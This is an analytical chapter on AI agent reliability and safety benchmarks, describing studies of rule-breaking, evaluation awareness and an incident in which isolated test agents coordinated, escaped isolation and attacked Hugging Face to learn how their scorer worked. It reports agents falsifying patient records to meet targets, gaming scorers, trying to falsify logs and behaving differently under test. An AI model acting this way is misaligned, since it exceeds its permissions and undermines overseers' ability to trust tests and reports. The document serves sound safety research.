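A test's scoring method can also hide what a model can do. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from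 unsafe ones to some extent.

### The same task five times

Average success is a poor measure of reliability, which is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs. Suppose a benefits office tests two agents, and each decides 80% of the test claims correctly. The first is wrong about every claimant with two employers and right about everyone else. The second has an 80% chance of getting any given claim right, and nobody can predict when it will fail. The office can send claimants with two employers to a caseworker and let the first agent decide the rest, but it has no such remedy for the second.

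*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with an airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. Each model attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the setting that deliberately adds randomness in the models that allowed it, so the remaining differences between those models' runs came from things like rounding and how busy the servers were.

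The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time, by a similar route and at a similar cost. Robustness is how much of its success rate it keeps when a tool breaks, a data format changes or a customer words the request differently. Predictability is how well the agent's confidence predicts its results. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks the rules of the job and how serious the damage is.

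To score the consistency of results, they take the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, *p*, and calculate

(2*p* − 1)²

They then average this over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds in five runs out of five has *p* = 1 and scores 1. A single failure lowers *p* to 0.8 and the score to 0.6², or 0.36. With two failures, the score is only 0.04. The formula treats success and failure alike, so an agent that fails all five times also scores 1. (Readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.)

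Over two years of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The two properties that clearly improved were calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, and compliance with the rules. The most capable models from each company scored highest on compliance. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

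Consistency barely changed between weaker and stronger models. An agent that could solve a task often failed at it on another attempt, and agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of tackling a task. The formula may also explain part of the result, since a small model that always fails a hard task gets a perfect consistency score on it. By this measure, the small lender's points rule would score higher than all 15 models, because it gives the same applicant the same answer every time. Robodebt's averaging was equally consistent, so a claimant who asked for a recalculation would have got the same wrong debt.

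The models usually coped with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. The researchers also checked whether agents reported higher confidence on tasks they got right than on tasks they got wrong. Recent models had improved at this on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse. An office that wants its agent to pass doubtful claims to a caseworker needs this ability. Good calibration isn't enough, because an agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks and reports 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but gives the office no help in choosing which claims to check.

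Even the small overall gain may partly reflect higher accuracy. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and predictability is based on the Brier score, the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the outcome. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an average squared gap of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²). For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, the gap is 0.09. The second agent is rated far more predictable, even though neither agent's stated confidence helps identify which tasks it will fail. Ren and colleagues had already found that, across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

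In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply to the objection that measuring reliability separately is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy must be consistent, but call the argument "correct at the limit but practically vacuous". Today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and a model that does well on a benchmark may still do badly after a small change in its input.

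The reply is convincing for agents that do a wide range of work, but less so for an agent that does a single job. The claims a benefits office handles don't get harder each year as models improve. If the office keeps buying better models, its error rate on those claims might fall so low that consistency hardly matters. The office would still have to show that this had happened, and it would be difficult to meet the requirement of tens of thousands of clean test claims.

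### Steady mistakes and erratic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what kind of mistakes models make as they grow. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose a thermometer in a room at 20 degrees reads 21, 22 and 23 on three attempts. The average reading is 22, so the bias is 2. The readings differ from that average by 1, 0 and 1, which gives a variance of about 0.67. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or about 4.67, and variance accounts for 14% of it. Subtracting 2 degrees from every reading would therefore remove most of the error. If variance made up 90% of the error, subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't help much.

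For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula that works with probabilities, and they asked each question at least 30 times to see how the answers varied. Their tests included Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They sorted questions by how long the largest of these models reasoned about them, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. Bigger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance also fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though they describe this trend as noisy.

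A larger model may fail less often at a hard task and yet be harder to correct, because more of its mistakes appear in some runs and not others. A tester who runs the task once could miss them. In every setting that Hägele and colleagues tried, longer reasoning or more actions was also associated with a larger share of error coming from variance. Among the Qwen3 models, that share was almost the same for all sizes when the reasoning was equally long, which suggests that the length of a job may matter more here than the size of the model. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of very capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, nearly all their measurements of bias come from questions with known answers, and a mostly erratic system can still do a lot of harm when it is consistently wrong.

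### Safety through inability to act

A robot holding a knife is told to put it down and warned that a child is nearby. It could leave the knife on the table, or open a drawer, put the knife inside and close it. Both plans follow the instruction. Another robot, with a worse planner, tries to put the knife in a drawer it hasn't opened and fails.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave 23 models written planning problems like this one, without pointing out what was dangerous. Most of their results come from a set of 1,044 problems that they chose for being difficult. They measured how many plans would work, and also what they call safety intention, the share of plans that avoid the danger whether or not they would work. To measure it for a plan that would fail, their software pretends that each step is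 possible. It opens the drawer for the robot, so to speak, and then checks whether anything dangerous happens. They found that

safe plans ≈ workable plans × safety intention

With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5 produced workable plans for 99.5% of the problems, and 81.4% of those plans were safe (its "safety intention"). It therefore produced a safe, workable plan for about 81% of all problems and a workable plan that would have been dangerous for about 18.5%. The last two columns below show the same calculation for other models.

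| Model | Workable plans | Safety intention | Workable and safe | Workable but dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27.3% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 18.5% |

The calculation is approximate and overestimates the share of safe plans by a few percentage points for most mid-range models, but the pattern is clear. The smallest model almost never endangered anyone, but only because almost none of its plans would have worked. The larger Llama model was only somewhat better at avoiding danger, but far more of its plans worked, so it produced over a hundred times as many safe plans and also many more dangerous ones.

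Across 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 27 percentage points more workable plans but only 4.5 points more safety intention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger open models complete more tasks safely mainly because they plan better. GPT-5 and two of Google's Gemini models had much higher safety intention, between 71% and 81%. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are also proprietary, reached only 55% and 50%, no better than the best open models. How a company trains its models therefore seems to matter more than their size, though companies disclose too little about their training to show which part helps.

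Coding agents can do this sort of damage. An agent that runs into a permission error may give every user full access to the files, or it may reset a database when a small change would have been enough. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in isolated copies of realistic software projects. Some projects had malicious instructions hidden in their files. Others offered a risky shortcut or contained a warning that an ordinary request would be unsafe there. The main measure is the share of runs with a harmful violation, which leaves out runs in which the model did no harm but failed at the task or refused needlessly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 54.7%.

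Leaving out those runs makes sense for studying how a model behaves when it acts, but an owner estimating how much damage to expect needs to include them.

| Model | Harmful, leaving out runs where it was incapable | Incapable | Harmful, counting all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 14.5% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 17.6% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.4% | 26.1% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.6% | 13.8% | 68.6% |

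In Hu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3 did harm in only slightly more of its runs than GPT-5.4. It behaved worse when it acted, but it more often found no way to do the task. Its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, found a way more often, and its harm rate across all runs was 15 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's. Acting more often would by itself have added about 9 of those points, and the other 6 came from doing harm more often when it acted. Other comparisons point the opposite way. Claude Opus 4.6 acted about as often as DeepSeek-V3.2 and did much less harm, and in the Qwen3.5 family the largest model had a slightly lower harm rate than the smallest.

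Inability can also raise a model's score on a safety test. AgentHarm tests agents on harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe, just like a refusal. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on AgentHarm, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of the weakest, scored as the safest. It may have refused many of the tasks, but on another test it was among the worst at ignoring malicious instructions planted in its tools' output.

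An owner can't rely for long on an agent being too weak to cause harm. If a shop gives a weak agent access to its customer database and nothing bad happens, the agent may have been unable to use that access. Switching to a better model removes this protection, even if the agent's authority and autonomy stay the same. The weak agent's trouble-free record is therefore not good evidence that the new one should keep the access.

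### Rules that get in the way of a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. In one scenario, a hospital research company tells an agent to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. Only 30 are eligible, and another 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit. The agent is supposed to recruit only patients who qualify, but it can edit their records. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the 25 results as probable typing errors, without any evidence, and replaced them with invented ones.

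The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 such scenarios, each in two versions: one demands the result, and the other only mentions it as desirable. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no deliberate violations in 80 runs, although with only 40 scenarios its true rate could still be as high as almost 9%. Grok 4.20 committed a deliberate violation in 62.8% of its runs, and most of the other models did so in 20% to 45% of theirs.

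Li and colleagues also compared models with their predecessors in nine product families. The newer model was safer in five families and less safe in four. Chance alone would produce a split that close about half the time, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a new model to be safer or less safe than the one it replaces. The results for model size were also mixed. The larger of OpenAI's two open models broke rules more often than the smaller one (36% against 29%), but Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max broke them less often than the smaller Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters (29% against 44%).

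Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate of deliberate violations but the third-highest average severity score. The severity scale runs from 0 to 5, and its low end includes negligence, so Llama was probably often careless but seldom cheated deliberately. Many models that did cheat could in some sense recognize that it was wrong, since they often judged their actions unethical when Li and colleagues later showed them what they had done. This fits the gap that Ren and colleagues noticed between identifying what is right and doing it.

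### What changes with capability

| As models become more capable | Property | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It improves | Moral knowledge and avoiding misconceptions | Ren and colleagues |
| It improves | Calibration and keeping to the rules of a job | Rabanser and colleagues |
| It improves | Completing a robot's task safely, mainly through better planning | Zhang and colleagues |
| It changes little | Getting the same result each time | Rabanser and colleagues |
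| It changes little | Choosing the safe plan, among open models | Zhang and colleagues |
| No clear direction | Refusing to break rules to meet a target | Li and colleagues |
| No clear direction | Refusing to blackmail or leak | Wang and colleagues |
| It gets worse | Resisting the answer a user favours, in models up to 2024 | Ren and colleagues |
| It can get worse | Total harm, where a weaker model would have failed to act | Hu and colleagues |
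| It may get worse | Making steady rather than erratic mistakes on the hardest questions | Hägele and colleagues |

These results contradict the strong claim, because several of the measures clearly rise or fall with capability. Calibration and compliance give some evidence that better models are safer, but DeepSeek's two models give some evidence that they are more dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and compliance improved because companies deliberately trained for them, though they can't confirm this from outside the companies. If they are right, consistency might also improve once companies work as hard on it.

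These results are consistent with the weak claim. Every model that Zhang and colleagues or Hu and colleagues tested, weak or strong, made some dangerous choices. A safe result on one test also did not guarantee safety on another kind of task. Claude Opus 4.7's predecessor did well on most of the older safety tests that Hu and colleagues tried but did harm in almost half its runs on their own test, so Opus 4.7's perfect score on ODCV-Bench may not carry over to other tasks.

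### What else could explain the results

Developers differ in how much work they put into safety, which could make safety correlate with capability even if capability has no effect on it. If the companies with the strongest models also spend the most on safety training, strong models will look safer. If one company releases a strong model with little safety training, strong models may look more dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed a good deal in safety depending on the developer. Comparing models within each company removes part of this problem, but only six companies had enough models for that, some with as few as four.

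The studies also measure capability differently. Wang and colleagues used exam results, Zhang and colleagues used parameter count, and Rabanser and colleagues compared reliability with accuracy and release date. A 2026 model differs from a 2024 model in many ways besides capability, including how its developer trained it to refuse requests.

The benchmarks are also narrow. Rabanser and colleagues' airline results rest on 26 tasks and one way of connecting a model to its tools. Nearly half the ODCV-Bench scenarios are about healthcare and medicine. The robots in Zhang and colleagues' study existed only as written descriptions, so the models never had to recognize a child in a camera image. Hu and colleagues did repeat 100 of their tasks with two other programs for running the agent. The models were incapable in 21% or 22% of runs instead of 11%, but their ranking by harm rate stayed broadly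 the same. A model's inability to act therefore depends partly on the tools around it, and an owner might remove that inability just by installing better tools.

Most of these studies rely on AI models to judge at least some of the results. Li and colleagues used four of the tested models as judges, though none judged its own runs for the main results. In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the four agreed on whether a run was a violation. This suggests the judgments were consistent, but four similar models could make the same mistakes. In SABER, fixed rules catch most of the harm, and the AI judge can add a violation but can't cancel one, so its false alarms would raise the harm rates. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by using software to check each plan against exact conditions. A better judge wouldn't help if a model recognised the test and behaved better than it would in real use.

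Companies have already replaced many of these models. Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues tested proprietary models in November 2025. A correlation from 2024 between capability and sycophancy reflects how companies trained their models then and may not hold for the ones they sell now.

These studies also include nothing as simple as the lender's points rule. The weakest systems they test are small language models, which can still hold a conversation and write some code, so the correlations can't be extended to much simpler systems. For those, the best evidence is still individual cases such as Robodebt and Epic's first sepsis model.

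## Problems that appear only in capable systems

Robodebt's software and Epic's first sepsis model failed badly, but neither could have misled an auditor on purpose, behaved well only during tests, or taught someone to make a nerve agent.

The threshold view is most convincing when it starts from harms like these. Each one requires an ability, and a system without it can't do the harm, however much autonomy and authority its owner gives it. If the small lender's points rule ran every bank in the country, it still couldn't lie to the directors. If these harms are also the worst that AI could do, it seems sensible to find the level of capability at which they begin and leave everything below it to ordinary engineers and courts.

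### The abilities these problems need

A deceptively misaligned system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and misleads them about it. To mislead them, it needs some model of what they will check and conclude. Misalignment without deception requires much less capability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a game-playing agent from about a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. Anyone watching the game could see that the agent had the wrong aim.

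Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell a test from real use. This requires knowing what tests look like, which a language model can learn from its training text. Simple software can also recognise a test if somebody programs in the signs. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. That software needed hardly any capability, because the engineers knew what the tests looked like and designed it to cheat. A capable model might come to behave the same way without anyone intending it.

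Dangerous-capability misuse happens when someone uses a system's expertise to do serious harm, such as building a weapon or attacking a power grid, that would have been harder without it. A dishonest loan officer can misuse the points rule by raising his cousin's score, but he gains no expertise from it. Unlike the problems of opacity, responsibility and verification, this one doesn't require anyone to delegate a decision. Even a chatbot that only answers questions, and so has no autonomy, can be misused this way, and human review doesn't prevent it when the person reading the answers is the one who means harm.

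Google DeepMind uses the threshold argument in practice. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the company tests whether a model has the capabilities needed for severe misuse, and adds protections against misuse only if it does. If the model lacks those capabilities, the company uses that inability as its argument that the model is safe.

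These problems don't begin at a fixed level of capability, however. Shah and colleagues note that supervising a system more capable than its overseer gets harder as the gap between them widens. That gap depends on the overseer as well as the system. A clerk who confirms four hundred refusals in a morning would miss a clumsy lie that a careful auditor would catch. Similarly, advice that would help a beginner build a weapon might be useless to a professional, who already knows it.

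### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell when it is being tested, could undermine verification. The benefits office's test of 30,000 claims relies on the system treating test claims and real ones alike. If the system can tell them apart and handles them differently, the results show only how it handles test claims, and testing another 30,000 wouldn't change that.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues studied 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. They recorded the numbers inside each model as it processed 203 pairs of prompts that contrasted testing with ordinary use. They used the average difference in these numbers between the two kinds of prompt to build a probe, which scores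 how test-like the numbers are for any new prompt. They report that, on 400 other prompts, the probe's ability to separate the two kinds grew with model size according to a power law, so each tenfold increase in size multiplied that ability by about the same factor.

They left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the pattern, because earlier work suggested that these models had seen some test data in training. The largest Gemma model did not fit the pattern well either. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used much the same method on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. Some of the results are below, with the probe's score given as an area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing.

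| Model | Parameters | Probe's score | Model's own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |

In the Gemma family, the smallest model was the best at recognising tests by either measure. The probe scored highest of all on the smallest Llama model, but that model's own answers were no better than guesses, and only 60% of them were readable. A probe shows what information a researcher can read from a model's internal numbers, but the model may not use that information. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that their law could help forecast deceptive behaviour, but neither study measured deception. Manek's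 is a short workshop paper on a different set of models, so it weakens the claim of a general law but doesn't settle what happens in the largest commercial models.

Training provides more direct evidence. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on an experimental OpenAI training run in which the model increasingly mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a later post about the same kind of training, reports that the model relied more on hints about what would earn a reward and less on direct instructions as reinforcement learning aimed at capability went on.

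Because OLMo 3 is an open model, researchers could test it at each stage of training. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, they ran 444 safety prompts eight times each on successive versions, and an AI judge checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be under test. Such mentions were very rare while the model was learning to predict text. They were common after it trained on worked examples, fell sharply when it trained on preferences between answers, and rose again on every benchmark during reinforcement learning. The model stayed the same size throughout, so size can't explain the changes, which the researchers attribute mostly to the training data. Training on preferences may also have taught the model to stop mentioning tests without making it any worse at recognising them.

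The effect on test results may still be small. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites an earlier study in which models mentioned being tested in about 3% to 6% of runs and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even if recognising the test caused the whole difference, the highest figures would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point (6% of 18). At 20.6% of runs, the same 18-point gap would add 3.7 points. These figures leave out any runs where a model recognised the test without mentioning it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests on current models.

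### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, as was also the case in the Medicare portal incident a few weeks earlier.

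Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Nearly all of these agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

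METR's researchers and their colleague concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, and to fail them for cheating. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 seemed to be mainly after information about the scorer, and about 30 after solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

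This fits the threshold view well. The agents had beliefs about their overseer, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because those beliefs were wrong. An agent with no beliefs about the scorer would presumably have submitted the flag and stopped.

It is less clear whether the attack was deceptive misalignment. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but very few refrained from it, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a person. Some worked on ways to falsify the records of what they had done. However, the investigators found that these agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and that the agents rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

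| Part of the incident | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| Finding unknown security flaws and combining them | Capability |
| Dividing work among hundreds of agents | Capability, and probably training in teamwork |
| Agents working for days on tasks with no known solution | Persistence, and poor testing of the tasks |
| Supposedly isolated agents using the same internal service | What OpenAI permitted and connected |
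| Monitors that OpenAI already had but did not run on these tests | Supervision |
| Signs of trouble in May that did not reach the right people | Supervision |

The break-in required capability, since a much weaker agent would have failed its task and left Hugging Face alone. But OpenAI's supervision was also poor. An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not realise what this activity meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs of this kind. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its usual setup for ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure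 during these tests.

OpenAI made both of those estimates itself, with hindsight. The outside investigators could not check them because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their work.

Greater capability made these existing lapses dangerous, although a weaker system could have revealed some of them. Tasks that nobody could solve would have shown up in any model's test results, and an ordinary script could have shown that isolated agents could leave files for each other. But nobody had much reason to look while the agents were too weak to exploit the lapses. The missing monitors would have attracted even less attention, because they would have had nothing serious to catch.

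### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

Shah and colleagues divide the ways AI can do harm partly by who, if anyone, intends it. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend. They define "knowingly" so broadly that it includes a learned bias. In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs repair. They add structural risks, in which harm comes from interactions among many people, organisations or systems and no single one is at fault.

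Robodebt's calculations and Epic's missed sepsis cases would count as mistakes, at least on the software's side. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because mistakes involve no adversary and standard safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce the risk. They think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They suggest remedies that include introducing systems in stages, keeping them away from decisions with extreme stakes, checking that each action is safe, and making the systems more capable. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, but it may also be more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

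Safety engineering can't reduce a risk if nobody applies it. Simple checks could have caught the faults in Robodebt and Epic's first model much earlier. A welfare department might say it lacked the expertise, but OpenAI had built monitors for this sort of behaviour and did not run them on the tests that went wrong.

This reply doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who consider only harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity. They call that "a very high bar" and accept that it partly explains why severe harm from mistakes is so rare. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people and would still fall far short of it. Their arguments are good reasons for a company building AGI to concentrate on misuse and misalignment, but they don't justify a benefits office neglecting mistakes.

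Ordinary engineering is still useful when a system might be misaligned. Google DeepMind's second line of defence is to treat the AI like an employee the company doesn't trust, by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues took this idea largely from computer security. These measures would also limit the harm from a mistake, although a capable system may look for ways around them.

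### Predicting a more intelligent system

Another argument for the threshold view is that systems become harder to predict as they become more intelligent. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this argument in an essay for a competition on the future of AI. They think prediction is more fundamental than alignment, because nobody can know that a system has good aims without knowing roughly what it will do.

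1. No intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated.
2. A method for predicting whether an AI system is safe would have to be simpler than the system itself.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system could run any such method, and so predict the result of its own deliberation.
4. So no method can predict with certainty that such a system is safe.

The argument rules out certainty, and so a proof of safety, but it leaves room for a well-supported estimate, which is all anyone has for a car or a medicine. As they point out, a person can be fairly confident that she won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking hard about it. But they argue that when the stakes are this high, an estimate needs a proven margin of error, and that nobody knows how to provide one for a very intelligent system.

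They also discuss a mathematical result that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe to run. But they point out that the same is true of deciding whether a program will behave like a calculator, and engineers still make reliable calculators. The result applies to software at every level of capability, so it doesn't support the threshold view.

Chess is a good test of the general idea. As with Deep Blue, a strong engine's moves are hard to predict, but a club player can be confident that it will beat her. Chess ratings put a number on this. If the engine is rated *d* points above her, its expected score in a game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, is

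1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

When they have equal ratings, the engine's expected score is 0.5, and she has little idea who will win. The expected score rises to 0.91 when the engine leads by 400 points and 0.99 when it leads by 800. As the engine improves, she can predict the result more easily even though its moves become harder to guess.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the same objection, using the Go program AlphaGo. They agree that safety doesn't require anyone to predict every move, but they think the objection works only if people already know the system's goal. People can safely assume they know the goal of a program that only plays Go, but training can give a more general system a goal its developers didn't intend. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze and later, when it has access to paint, paints the ground red.

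The chess example also has a limitation that they don't mention. Every legal way of winning at chess is harmless, so nobody needs to know which one the engine will choose. When some ways of reaching a goal are harmful, knowing the goal isn't enough to predict whether the system will cause harm. OpenAI could reasonably have predicted that its agents would try very hard to get a passing score, but it did not predict that they would attack another company to do so, and that attack caused the harm.

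Limiting a system's authority can make up for much of this uncertainty. If a shop's agent can only approve or refuse refunds of up to $50, it can't lose the shop more than $50 on any request, and nobody has to predict its reasoning to know that. The limit is reliable only if the agent can't get around it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did get around the controls meant to isolate them. Weak systems can be unpredictable too, like the adaptive controllers that suddenly began to oscillate, but those controllers could only adjust the process they were connected to.

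Supervising a very capable system may also require a second such system, which can be just as hard to trust. The records of the Hugging Face attack were far too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out, and they found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

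### The effect on the weak and strong claims

None of this refutes the weak claim, which is about opacity, responsibility and verification. Robodebt's software could not have deceived anyone on purpose, but claimants still got no explanation of their debts.

Some of the abilities described here weaken the strong claim that the original three problems are equally hard to solve at every level of capability, because they make those problems harder. If deception, test recognition and misuse were only additional problems, the claim could survive, since it isn't about how many other problems there are. But a model that recognises tests can make their results unreliable as evidence that it works, and one that misleads its overseers can give a false explanation of its decisions. The lender's points rule can be secret and wrong, but an auditor who obtains the code can run it on old applications without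 wondering whether it behaves differently because she is testing it.

The threshold view is therefore right that some serious problems arise only in capable systems. But it doesn't follow, as the view claims, that safety problems matter only above that level of capability. The Hugging Face incident partly counts against this claim, because several of the lapses that allowed the attack were ordinary failures of permission, supervision and testing that OpenAI could have corrected before its agents could exploit them.

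## When safety work should begin

The weak claim is only one step in the argument that safety work should start now. The full argument is as follows.

1. Opacity, responsibility gaps and missing verification can arise at any level of capability once an organisation delegates decisions.
2. Organisations already delegate decisions to machines.
3. At present stakes, the resulting harm is worth the cost of preventing it.
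4. Work done now would prevent some of that harm.
5. So safety work should begin now.

Whether a harm is worth preventing depends on how large it is and how much prevention costs. If a robotic lawnmower keeps missing one corner of the lawn and its owner can't find out why, the machine is opaque, but nobody needs to investigate. Suppose a lender makes 2,000 decisions a year and wrongly refuses 40 applicants, at a cost of $500 each. A yearly audit that costs $5,000 and catches half of these mistakes prevents $10,000 of harm. For a lender with a tenth as many applicants, the same audit prevents only $1,000 of harm and isn't worth its price.

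"Safety work" can mean repairing a system that is already making decisions or doing research on systems that nobody has built yet, and whether the work would help depends on which kind it is. The weak claim, that the faults can exist now, directly supports repairs. It supports research on future systems only if lessons from present ones carry over. For example, checking Robodebt's letters against payslips would have helped claimants in 2016, but it would not have shown anyone how to supervise an agent that recognises tests.

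### Reasons to start early

The simplest reason to start safety work now is that fixing existing systems helps people straight away. Robodebt produced more false debts every month it ran, so stopping it sooner would have prevented some of them, whatever anyone forecast about artificial intelligence.

Another reason is that systems get harder to change. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. A programmer could rewrite the small lender's points rule in an afternoon during its first week. Five years later, the programmer has left, and the lender has built its sales targets and investor agreements around the rule's approval rate. Hospitals came to depend on Epic's sepsis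 alerts in much the same way.

Early action is easy but poorly informed, so Collingridge's dilemma is not simply an argument for acting early. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse. A benefits office following this advice would keep some caseworkers who can still decide claims by hand, and would avoid a ten-year contract with its software supplier.

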